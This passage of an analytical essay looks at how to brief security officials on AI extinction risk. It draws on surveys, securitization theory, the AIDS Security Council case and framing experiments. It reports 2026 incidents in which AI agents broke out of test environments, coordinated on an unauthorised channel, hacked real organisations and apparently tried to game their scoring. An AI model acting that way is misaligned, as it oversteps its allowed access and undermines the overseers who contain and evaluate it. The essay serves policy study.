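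ControlAI and CeSIA's head disagree about how much one meeting can achieve. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* claims that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. CeSIA's head expects a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing by itself, because people change their priorities only after they hear the same thing from several independent sources. They are probably measuring different outcomes, since one conversation may be enough to get a signature, but changing what a ministry works on takes longer.

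The comments on Alfour's post also give some support to Soares's point about suspicion. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before it campaigned about extinction. Another commenter called the deepfakes campaign misleading, which Alfour denied, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Whoever is right, an organisation that talks about one danger while it is known to fear another has to expect people to question its motives.

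### From lawmakers to security officials

Security officials differ from lawmakers in ways that count both for and against speaking to them as plainly. A lawmaker can take up any subject and publicly support a campaign on it, but a serving official works within a remit and normally can't sign a campaign's statement, so ControlAI couldn't use its main measure of success with him. He will also want to know what his own office should do about the danger, which a backbencher can leave to the government. On the other hand, some security officials plan for nuclear war, so they may be harder to shock than the average member of the House of Lords.

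*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology entrepreneur, argues that extinction is the worst subject for getting ordinary voters to sign petitions and write letters. But the author credits ControlAI with using it well with parliamentarians. Officials need to understand the danger well enough to do their jobs, but they don't need to feel angry enough to join a protest.

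Soares has collected a few reactions to advance copies of the book from people in the security world. Several former officials praised it warmly. The most informative comment came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He had read the book's claim in its strongest form and was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. However, publishers choose such comments because they are favourable, and retired officials can be more open-minded in print than those who still answer to a minister.

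### What security practitioners already think

Shanahan also co-wrote the foreword to a survey that gives much better evidence. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Eighty-seven percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, senior diplomats, intelligence leaders and former White House staff.

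| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
| Which threats from AI to US national security are in your top three? | Adversarial misuse, 72 percent of respondents; automated disinformation, 51; security flaws in AI systems, 39; humans gradually ceding agency to AI, 39 |
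| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1 percent |

The median respondent put the probability that AI would escape human control within ten years at 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. In its own press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology wrongly claims that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape. If that were true, the other two-thirds might have thought it impossible.

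The press release also describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", while the report mentions only AI that operates outside human control. An agent that escapes control for a weekend until an engineer shuts it down fits the report's description but not the press release's. If respondents read the question differently, that could explain part of the very wide spread in their answers.

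The sample isn't representative of security officials. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and asked some of them to suggest others, and those who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. In the sample, 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and was a partner in the wider project. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top, so the exact gap between misuse and the other threats may not mean much.

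Opinion may have moved the other way since then. Tkeshelashvili noted in the press release that respondents had answered before the summer's incidents in which advanced AI models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. She was sure those incidents would have influenced the results.

### How much recasting the official still needs

Many of the respondents already thought it fairly likely that AI would escape control, and several said their colleagues neglect the danger. One worried about not knowing what people had outsourced to AI or which human skills had declined as a result. Even allowing generously for the sample's limits, these answers don't fit the adviser's assumption that officials can't bear to hear about this risk.

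Most of them doubted the death toll. According to the press release, 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that most put the chance below 10 percent. Someone might give a 33 percent chance of AI outside human control and a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe. Even if he thinks the catastrophe could happen only through loss of control, he gives at most about a 15 percent chance (5 divided by 33) that losing control would kill so many people.

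This is a reason not to use A alone with such people. If the adviser uses only A, she tells them that an AI agent may disobey, which they already believe, and leaves out the scale of the harm, which is where they disagree with her. She would do better to spend her half hour explaining why she thinks an escaped system might kill a great many people, and letting them argue with her.

B has a similar problem. Respondents already put misuse in their top three more often than any other threat, so a briefing about terrorists would confirm their priorities without informing them about the adviser's. The 72 percent does show which terms are familiar to security people, and misuse may be a good place to begin. But respondents could rank misuse first and still give a high probability to losing control, as many evidently did, so the adviser doesn't have to pretend that one is the other.

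They do seem to need help with what to do. Respondents complained that no framework, threshold or process exists for acting on a sign that people are losing control of an AI system. Among the 42 who answered questions on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits, and nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. The insider comparison is useful here because a ministry already has procedures for an employee who turns against it, such as withdrawing his access and going through his records. An official who accepts the danger can ask which of those procedures would work on a program and which would fail because the program has copied itself elsewhere.

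The official in the example has never worked on AI, so he has more in common with García Martínez's lawmakers than with most people in the survey. He may need the signatures, the bridge and the explanation of how engineers grow an AI system before the main fear makes sense to him. The adviser can find out by asking how likely he thinks people are to lose control of an AI system in the next ten years. If he says a third, she can go straight to the scale. If he asks what she means by losing control, she can tell him about the insider first and still have 25 minutes for the rest.

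## The case that a security frame changes the problem

Suppose the adviser tells the official her main fear as plainly as Soares would like, calls it a national security problem, and he believes her. The response then depends a good deal on his ministry, where people classify what they learn, look for an adversary and sometimes act without much public debate. Scholars of securitization worry that she has changed the problem by bringing it to the ministry as a security matter, even though everything she told him was accurate.

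### Declaring a threat

The theory comes from a 1998 account by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises and applies to AI. Buzan and his colleagues use the term "securitizing move" for a declaration by someone with influence that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. If the audience accepts it, the government gains permission for measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

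This definition applies whether or not the danger is real. A government could securitize an approaching asteroid or a harmless minority by the same steps, so calling an issue "securitized" does not accuse anyone of lying. The theory is useful here because it draws attention to something a fact-checker would miss. An official in a security ministry and an official at a product-safety regulator could hold identical beliefs about AI and still respond differently. The regulator will probably ask the developer for test results and publish a draft rule for comment. The security official is more likely to ask which foreign power is involved and who has clearance to read the file.

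Later researchers added a milder category, in which people treat something as a security matter without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a scheme with three categories, to which the last column here adds examples:

| How people treat an issue | What they describe | What this justifies | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a threat | Direct harm to the survival of something they value | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | A crash programme to beat a rival |
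| As a risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Keeping agents off a network until testers have tried to make them disobey |
| As ordinary politics | Something people can measure and adjust | Trade-offs with other goods | Accepting a slower service in return for fewer errors |

Opening C, the rival who will dominate us, belongs in the first row, and Opening A, the disobedient agent, belongs in the second. The adviser's main fear is harder to place because she is describing a threat to survival but may want only precautions.

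### AIDS at the Security Council

The best-documented attempt to recast a problem in this way concerns AIDS. On 10 January 2000, US Vice-President Al Gore chaired the UN Security Council's *4087th Meeting* (2000) and told members that the Council had never before discussed a health issue as a security threat in more than half a century. He said AIDS was a security crisis for sub-Saharan Africa because it threatened the military and other institutions that "define and defend the character of a society".

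Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, argued that AIDS was causing social and economic crises by overwhelming hospitals, orphaning millions of children and killing teachers. He said these crises threatened political stability and, in already unstable countries, would lead to more conflict, which would spread the virus further. Mark Malloch Brown, who ran the UN's development programme, called AIDS "the world's most dangerous insurgency."

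Annan had a strong case for acting on AIDS without the security argument. He told the Council that AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa the previous year as armed conflict had, and anyone who cares about those lives can act on that figure without a theory about how AIDS affects armies.

Gore exaggerated when he said that AIDS deaths in the coming decade would rival the number of people killed in all the wars of the twentieth century. According to the Bangladeshi delegate, the disease had killed 2.6 million people worldwide in 1999, and 33 million were living with the virus. Even if all 33 million had died within ten years, the total would have been well below the death toll of the Second World War alone.

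Namibia's health minister, Dr Amathila, had more practical concerns. She said HIV wasn't really the Council's business, although ending wars would free money for health. She wanted drug companies to sell to African governments at subsidised prices. She also described meeting an old man in a remote village who kept telling young people to use condoms but had never seen one, so she left him one.

Six months later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1308* (2000). Its wording was much more careful than Gore's, stating that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council sends out peacekeepers, and most of the resolution's practical part dealt with AIDS among them. It encouraged their governments to offer training, treatment, and voluntary and confidential testing. On access to treatment more generally, which Amathila had pleaded for, the Council expressed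 "keen interest in additional discussion".

Other officials soon dropped the caution. Singer (2002) quotes Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, calling AIDS "a clear and present danger to the world", and his colleague Paula Dobriansky calling it a threat to security and global stability, "plain and simple". Singer thought the mechanisms were barely understood and tried to explain them, arguing that AIDS would deplete armies, make wars more likely and multiply their effects.

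### Were soldiers more likely to have HIV?

Much of this argument relied on the belief that African soldiers had higher infection rates than civilians. Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae (2006), in *AIDS, security and the military in Africa*, checked that belief and three others against newer evidence. They concluded that all four needed substantial revision.

| Common belief | What Whiteside and colleagues concluded |
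|---|---|
| Soldiers have higher rates of HIV than civilians | Not necessarily. Rates depend on who serves, where they go, the stage of the local epidemic and what commanders do about it |
| AIDS will cripple armies | It could, and may have done so in isolated cases, but armies are generally well placed to withstand it |
| War spreads the virus | The evidence is meagre. Specific risks such as population movements and changing sexual networks matter more |
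| AIDS could disrupt national and international security | Still speculative |

The findings of Whiteside and his colleagues removed much of the support for the claim that had brought AIDS to the Council, though "speculative" doesn't mean false and they did not conclude that armies could ignore the disease. The findings had no bearing on the original problem, that AIDS was killing enormous numbers of people. A finance minister who had paid for AIDS programmes only to protect the army would have had a reason to cut them in 2006, even though the disease was as dangerous to everyone else as before.

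When an adviser recasts a risk in a way that adds a factual claim, she makes a second prediction, which may be wrong even if her main fear is reasonable. For example, she might tell an official that AI could disable his network. He should know which of the two predictions she would still defend if the other turned out to be wrong.

The speakers in 2000 didn't have the 2006 evidence, and Annan's account was a sensible guess about countries in terrible trouble, so it would be unfair to call it spin. "Plain and simple" is harder to defend, since Singer, who broadly agreed with Dobriansky, could see that experts hadn't explained how the threat worked. Whether Dobriansky was spinning depends on how much she knew about the gaps in their explanation.

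### What the recasting gained

At the meeting, Gore announced that his administration would ask Congress for another $100 million for the worldwide fight against AIDS, making $325 million in total, and for $50 million for vaccines. For the first time, it would also ask for money for the US military to work on AIDS with other countries' armed forces. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, told the Council that the United States had trebled its commitment in six months.

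Most of this money was for ordinary health work, such as caring for patients and preventing mothers from passing the virus to their children. The security frame therefore didn't stop Gore from choosing sensible remedies. But it's difficult to say how much of the money the frame brought in. Gore had announced an increase of $100 million the year before, so he may have used the Council to publicise a priority his government already had. The sums were also small compared with the $1 billion to $3 billion a year that Piot estimated Africa required.

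In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) accepted that security language could bring attention and resources, but weighed these gains against several possible harms. Military and intelligence organisations might take over work from civil society, and they have the power to override the liberties of people with HIV. Governments might help other countries only when their own interests were at stake, and might treat their soldiers and elites first because those people keep the state running. Activists had also spent years persuading the public to see people with HIV as ordinary neighbours, which is harder when officials describe the illness as an overwhelming threat.

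Resolution 1308 gives partial support to these worries. The Council concentrated on people in uniform, as Elbe's argument would predict, but it asked for testing to be voluntary and confidential, which respects people's liberties rather than overriding them. The Council returned to the subject in 2011. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said then that people had once seen uniformed personnel mainly as a risk to civilians and now understood that they were part of prevention and care. He had an institutional interest in saying so, but his remark suggests that involving soldiers can do some good.

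Rushton doubts that anyone fully securitized HIV at the UN, since security never became the main way people there discussed the disease. That seems right by the theory's own definition. The Council accepted part of Gore's claim, in a hedged form, and then recommended training and counselling rather than exceptional measures. If the move only half succeeded, we can't attribute much of the gains or harms to it.

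Elbe didn't think securitization theory could settle whether the frame was worth using. He hoped that people who understood the dangers could at least describe the links between AIDS and security in a less harmful way. Selgelid and Enemark add, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, that "security" loses its force if people use it too loosely. An official who has heard that climate, migration and microchips are all security threats may not react much when the adviser adds AI to the list.

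### Borrowing the engineers' words

The most detailed complaint about security language in AI comes from Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They think AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of a race with China and of threats to human existence to weaken the standards that military systems once met.

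Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure how dangerous a technology is, while the public and its representatives decide how much danger to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks people already tolerate. He proposed this limit during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why a race with China should excuse anyone from setting limits for AI.

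Safety engineers turn such limits into strict numerical targets. They grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed, and a system in the top grade may fail at most once in every 10,000 times. To show that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment, they write a "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence.

AI companies use the term "safety case" more loosely. Khlaaf and West quote proposals in which a safety case supports the claim that models won't "autonomously attempt to strategically undermine our safety measures", without giving a failure rate or defining "undermine". They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In security work, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI developers use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A military officer who has to approve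 a system may hear these terms and assume it has passed the tests they usually refer to.

Recasting is most likely to mislead when the borrowed term already has an exact meaning in the listener's work. If an adviser calls a program an "insider", a security official knows she is making a comparison, because a program isn't literally an employee. But if she says "safety case" to someone who uses that term in his work, he has no reason to think she means anything else by it. She may not realize she has misled him, because she may have learned the term from colleagues who use it differently. She can easily correct this by saying, "We call this a safety case, but it wouldn't meet your standard for an aircraft."

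Khlaaf and West are less convincing about what caused the decline in standards. They describe a Pentagon task force on generative AI that evaluated general capabilities instead of using established defence methods, and that ended with a new unit for rapid experiments. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models weren't recommended for operational use. These examples suggest that parts of the Pentagon were in a hurry, but they don't establish that warnings about extinction were the reason, since generals have long wanted new technology quickly.

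The complaint also treats very different people as one group. Khlaaf and West write that proponents of AI safety are working to accelerate the use of AI in defence. That may describe a company that sells to the Pentagon and warns of Chinese AI, but ControlAI talks about extinction because it wants a ban. The race explains the pressure on standards far better than the fear of losing control does, and people with that fear have strong reason to want Starr's limits. The AI Now Institute, in its summary of the paper, wants society to decide "How safe is safe enough?", and an adviser worried about loss of control could ask the official the same question.

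Another critic thinks that warnings about extinction do harm even without the race. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that AI documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president repeated the warning about extinction that company heads had signed that May, and moments later praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril infers that the executives raised distant dangers to draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. The order of events is consistent with his theory, but also with the executives being sincere and their warning impressing politicians. Either way, an adviser who states her main fear should expect it to compete for attention with harms that people are already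 suffering.

### Which security frame?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. Two official documents differed sharply.

| Share of all labelled passages | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
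| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. The commission had a national security mandate, while the White House was directing civilian departments, so each probably wrote about AI in terms of its existing job. The figures describe how officials talk but can't prove what effect that talk had, because the researchers chose the texts and didn't trace which policies followed.

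Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's discussion of consequences is more useful to the adviser, because they don't treat every security frame as harmful. A government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons may tighten the screening of DNA orders, which protects people in other countries too. A government that wants to stop China from copying its best models may make companies guard those models better, which also keeps them from terrorists. But a government that mainly wants to beat its rivals may put AI to military use, take fewer precautions and refuse international agreements. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities. At the extreme, the two writers imagine a country bombing a rival's data centres before the rival can pull ahead.

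They conclude that the effect depends more on how someone describes the threat and which measures they choose than on whether they want to protect a nation or all of humanity. They count loss of control among the threats that could lead governments to cooperate, since it would endanger every country. This supports A and B over C. The racing-or-pacing calculation also revealed a danger in C, but here the danger goes beyond one official's mistake because the rival's officials are listening too.

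Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had made this point about race rhetoric in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The talk can do damage even if nobody is racing yet. If the adviser tells her government that its rival is racing, and the government responds by racing, the rival's advisers can then truthfully say the same about her government.

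Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to treat AI as a risk to manage and, where possible, as a matter of ordinary politics. They point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests, much as drug and aircraft makers already do. That requirement could be justified without declaring an emergency, but they think that requiring registration and government control of every powerful system probably could not.

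### When the agents broke in

Defenders of security language can reply that some AI risks are security risks in the ordinary sense. This reply became much stronger in the summer of 2026. During a July test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

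At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A company whose computers have been broken into can call its security team without a theory of political speech. The team doesn't need emergency powers to close the hole, find out what the intruder took and warn others. This is the kind of security work in the middle row of the first table. Since "security" is the accurate word for it, an adviser who describes these events to the official is hardly recasting anything.

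The incidents also count against part of Khlaaf and West's argument. In 2025 they called it speculative to attribute autonomy to these models, which is hard to maintain after hundreds of agents coordinated an attack their developers hadn't authorised. But the incidents strengthen the case for their engineering advice, because a traditional hazard analysis is meant to identify what a system could damage if its test environment were badly configured.

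The adviser should not overstate what the incidents show. The agents were taking hacking tests, so they were already looking for ways to break in, and nobody died. The incidents make A nearly undeniable. They give some support to her fear about far more capable systems, though an official can accept every detail and still think extinction very unlikely. They do not support C, since no foreign government sent the agents.

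### Dishonest or unwise?

Suppose the adviser can foresee that the official's ministry will respond badly to an accurate warning, for instance by classifying the test results, which would stop outside researchers from checking them. Does that make her briefing dishonest?

A harmful result doesn't make her advice dishonest if the official understood the danger and would have decided the same way after hearing everything she knows. She may have been unwise to go to him, and if the harm was obvious and serious she may deserve blame. But people can cause harm by telling the truth to the wrong person, and nobody would call that lying. If we called every regrettable effect dishonest, we would have no word for what is wrong with C, which gives the official a false picture of what she thinks will happen.

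The answer changes when the bad policy results from a false belief she gave him. Entman pointed out that a frame usually suggests a remedy, so an official who hears an expert say "this is a security problem" will reasonably assume she thinks security measures would help. If she believes secrecy would make loss of control more likely, and keeps quiet because she wants his support, she has misled him about what he has to decide, which is spin even if she described the danger accurately.

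She doesn't have to predict everything a ministry might do. Some of the harms Elbe feared from the AIDS frame don't appear in the Council's resolution, and the official knows his colleagues far better than she does. She can add what he can't know, such as how much developers rely on outside researchers to find faults in their systems.

If she expects the ministry to respond to a warning about loss of control with a crash programme, she may also be tempted to leave that risk out and talk about terrorists instead. That would again mislead the security official by omission. She would do better to take her warning to a product-safety regulator first, since choosing whom to brief deceives nobody. If she does brief the security official, she can tell him why his likely response worries her: "Your people know how to contain an insider, and I'd like their help. But if this turns into a secret programme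 to build the most powerful system first, I think we'd be more likely to lose control of it."

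## Experiments on recast messages

The adviser has assumed that her wording affects what the official does. Nisbet and Mooney assumed the same about scientists and the public, and concluded that experts who don't recast a subject for their audience will go unheard. Some critics doubt that recasting achieves much. Others think it works but worry about what it leaves people believing or caring about. Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* argues that people support shared goods such as Britain's health service without asking whether they get out what they put in. It adds that inviting them to ask would damage that habit, and that selfish arguments for climate policy may do the same.

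Experiments can help with this disagreement if we keep track of what each one measured. Getting someone's attention, changing their estimate of a danger and winning their support for a law are different effects, and many studies measure only one.

### Pollution for conservatives

American conservatives tend to care less than liberals about the environment, and Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that the usual messages were part of the reason. Earlier research had found that conservatives give more weight than liberals to purity, loyalty and authority, and less to fairness and protecting others from harm. Coders rated 51 environmental videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and harm was the strongest moral theme in both sets. Feinberg and Willer therefore tried messages that appealed to purity instead.

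They recruited 308 people through Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, and randomly assigned each of them a text. One text described the destruction of nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. Another described contamination, with pictures of smog, dirty drinking water and a forest full of rubbish. The rest of the participants read a history of neckties. Among more conservative readers, the purity text raised scores on all three of the main questionnaires:

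| Outcome | Points above the harm text | Points above the neckties |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-environmental attitudes | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Support for environmental laws | 0.56 | 0.29 (p = 0.07, so weaker evidence) |
| Belief in global warming | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The necktie column is the better baseline for judging the purity text's effect, because conservatives seem to have scored slightly lower after the harm text than after the necktie text. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), the average participant was at 3.06. The table's "conservative" is one standard deviation to the right of that, at about 4.4, which is barely right of centre.

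The headline of a Reason magazine article about the study, *How to "Spin" Conservatives Into Worrying About the Environment*, calls the method spin. That seems unfair for the first two rows, since dirty water is a real problem and a good reason to want cleaner water. The third row is harder to defend. Feinberg and Willer describe the text as being about contamination, and rubbish in a forest is no evidence that humans are warming the planet. Readers moved towards a belief that climate scientists share, partly because of disgust and apparently without learning why scientists hold it. The same method could presumably have moved them towards a false belief, and they would have had no better way of noticing.

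Later studies have given moral recasting some support. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016) found that it could influence how much people gave to an environmental charity, which is stronger evidence than answers on a questionnaire. Baldwin and Lammers (2016) tested a related idea and reported that conservatives respond better to environmental messages about the past than to ones about the future, but other researchers failed to replicate some of their findings.

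### Health, security and the economy

In December 2010 Nisbet, Myers and two other colleagues tested framing by showing 1,127 Americans an article on climate change that emphasised the environment, public health or national security. The three versions had the same structure and were each about 610 words long. Readers clicked on every sentence that made them hopeful or angry.

The health article produced the most hope overall and the security article the most anger. The anger was strongest among people the researchers called "Doubtful" and "Dismissive" about climate change, who lean conservative. The two sentences in the three articles that most often angered these readers were both about security. One reported that the Pentagon expected warming to harm national security, and the other called action on climate a "win-win". Myers and her colleagues thought these readers may have felt that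 someone was exploiting a value they cared about to convince them of a problem they dismissed. They may also have found the claim implausible.

Only about 110 of the Doubtful and Dismissive readers would have seen the security article, and clicking on a sentence doesn't show whether a reader changed his mind about the climate. A security official is less likely than these readers to be annoyed by a mention of the Pentagon. But he might well resent a visitor who has learned his vocabulary just for the meeting, particularly if he suspects that she is really there about something else.

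In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) report two experiments with 1,664 Americans. They justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, its economic benefits, its effects on communities or, in one experiment, its health benefits. They measured participants' support for policies, willingness to change their own behaviour, and willingness to act as environmental citizens. No justification made a statistically significant difference to any of these, either in the whole sample or among climate sceptics. Some of the estimated effects on sceptics' policy support were negative. Bernauer and McGrath deliberately copied parts of the design from an earlier study by Bain and colleagues that had found recasting effective, but they didn't reproduce the effect.

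Their explanation is that people arrive at such an experiment "pre-treated", having already heard years of argument about the climate, so one more paragraph changes little. They also suspect that many studies with null results never get published, which would make recasting look more effective than it is. Because the benefit is doubtful, they advise policymakers to keep risk reduction as the main justification.

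They allowed for one possible exception, people who know little about the subject or have no firm opinion. The official who has never worked on AI is such a person. If they are right, the adviser's choice of opening will influence him more than it would a voter who is well read on climate change. That gives her a better reason to recast, but it also makes him easier to mislead.

The evidence on messages that make climate change feel closer is similarly unsettled. Keller and colleagues (2022) concluded that researchers define and measure psychological distance too inconsistently for their findings to support a general strategy. Van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) argue that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, in which case such messages would do little to change their perceptions.

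A much larger trial gives reason for caution about asking people what persuades them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The experiment compared urgent instructions to attend a local climate event with polite invitations, and varied the pictures. People said they would be persuaded by the opposite of what actually persuaded them. The trial tested tone more than content, but the same caution about self-reports applies to several of the studies on AI.

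The climate studies support a modest version of Nisbet and Mooney's claim. Appealing to a listener's moral values can shift attitudes, at least for a while and in some groups. Listing extra benefits often has no effect, and framing climate change as a security issue can annoy people.

### Extinction against jobs, children and weapons

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

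Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which come closest to Opening B, ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about extinction came last overall. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes, and most other groups put them last or second to last.

This method is good for ranking messages but poor for measuring how well any of them works. One of the 18 messages would have come last even if all of them had strongly affected everyone. There was no comparison group that saw no messages, and nobody asked participants what they believed about AI before or afterwards. With only three messages per theme, a single clumsy one could lower a theme's result, as happened with mental health.

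Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of their willingness was genuine. The lab's project page, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, acknowledges that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

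Extinction ranked last in both studies. Jobs ranked first in America but did only moderately well in Britain, perhaps because the countries differ or because the researchers asked different questions. The trend in public opinion is also unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 percent, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both cite research by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works.

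A national security frame has had less direct testing. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about several ways to oversee advanced AI. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent and was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, according to the institute's website. In the same survey, 84 percent wanted Congress to make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, so these results don't show that the word "security" put people off.

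Speakers may be able to raise both near and distant dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 that recorded members' reactions to messages about AI. One story appealed to men and women, both liberal and conservative. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. These were small discussions rather than a randomised trial, but the order is worth trying because it uses familiar harms to introduce the unfamiliar ones rather than to replace them.

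### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Most of these studies measured whether people would act, but *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) measured what people believed. It tested the complaint, also made by Kayser-Bril, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

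The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. These shifts are small, but people saw only five headlines.

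The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause present harms. These mixed results are a little weaker than the article's title suggests, but they give the distraction theory little support.

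Governments could be distracted even if individuals aren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A citizen can worry about two things at once more easily than a ministry with one AI team can work on both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions a different part of the complaint, the claim that talk of extinction has inflated interest and investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk.

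Given this result, telling the official about loss of control, the adviser's main fear, probably won't make him stop caring about terrorists. She therefore has one less excuse for leaving it out.

### Persuasive and honest

These results don't show which messages are honest. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a favourable or an unfavourable account of AI's effects on the environment. The favourable account made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise AI, while the unfavourable one raised support for regulation. If persuasion were a sign of honesty, we would have to call both accounts honest, even though they left readers with different pictures of the same industry.

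An effective message can even depend on a listener's mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss news reports about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so the reports may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They recommend using this tendency to raise concern about AI. A campaigner could tell such a story honestly by saying how rare or common these deaths seem to be. If she left that out, she would be relying on a false impression she had been told to expect.

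A message's failure to persuade doesn't prove anything about its honesty either. A reader who scores low on willingness to act after reading about extinction may have fully understood the warning and decided that extinction is improbable, or that a petition won't help.

### An experiment on accuracy

To test whether a recasting is honest, researchers would have to measure whether it brings listeners closer to the truth. On AI, they can't simply check listeners' answers against the facts, because experts disagree about the main danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for their top three concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of their lists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the worst misconception was that catastrophe is impossible, while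 another thought it was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI.

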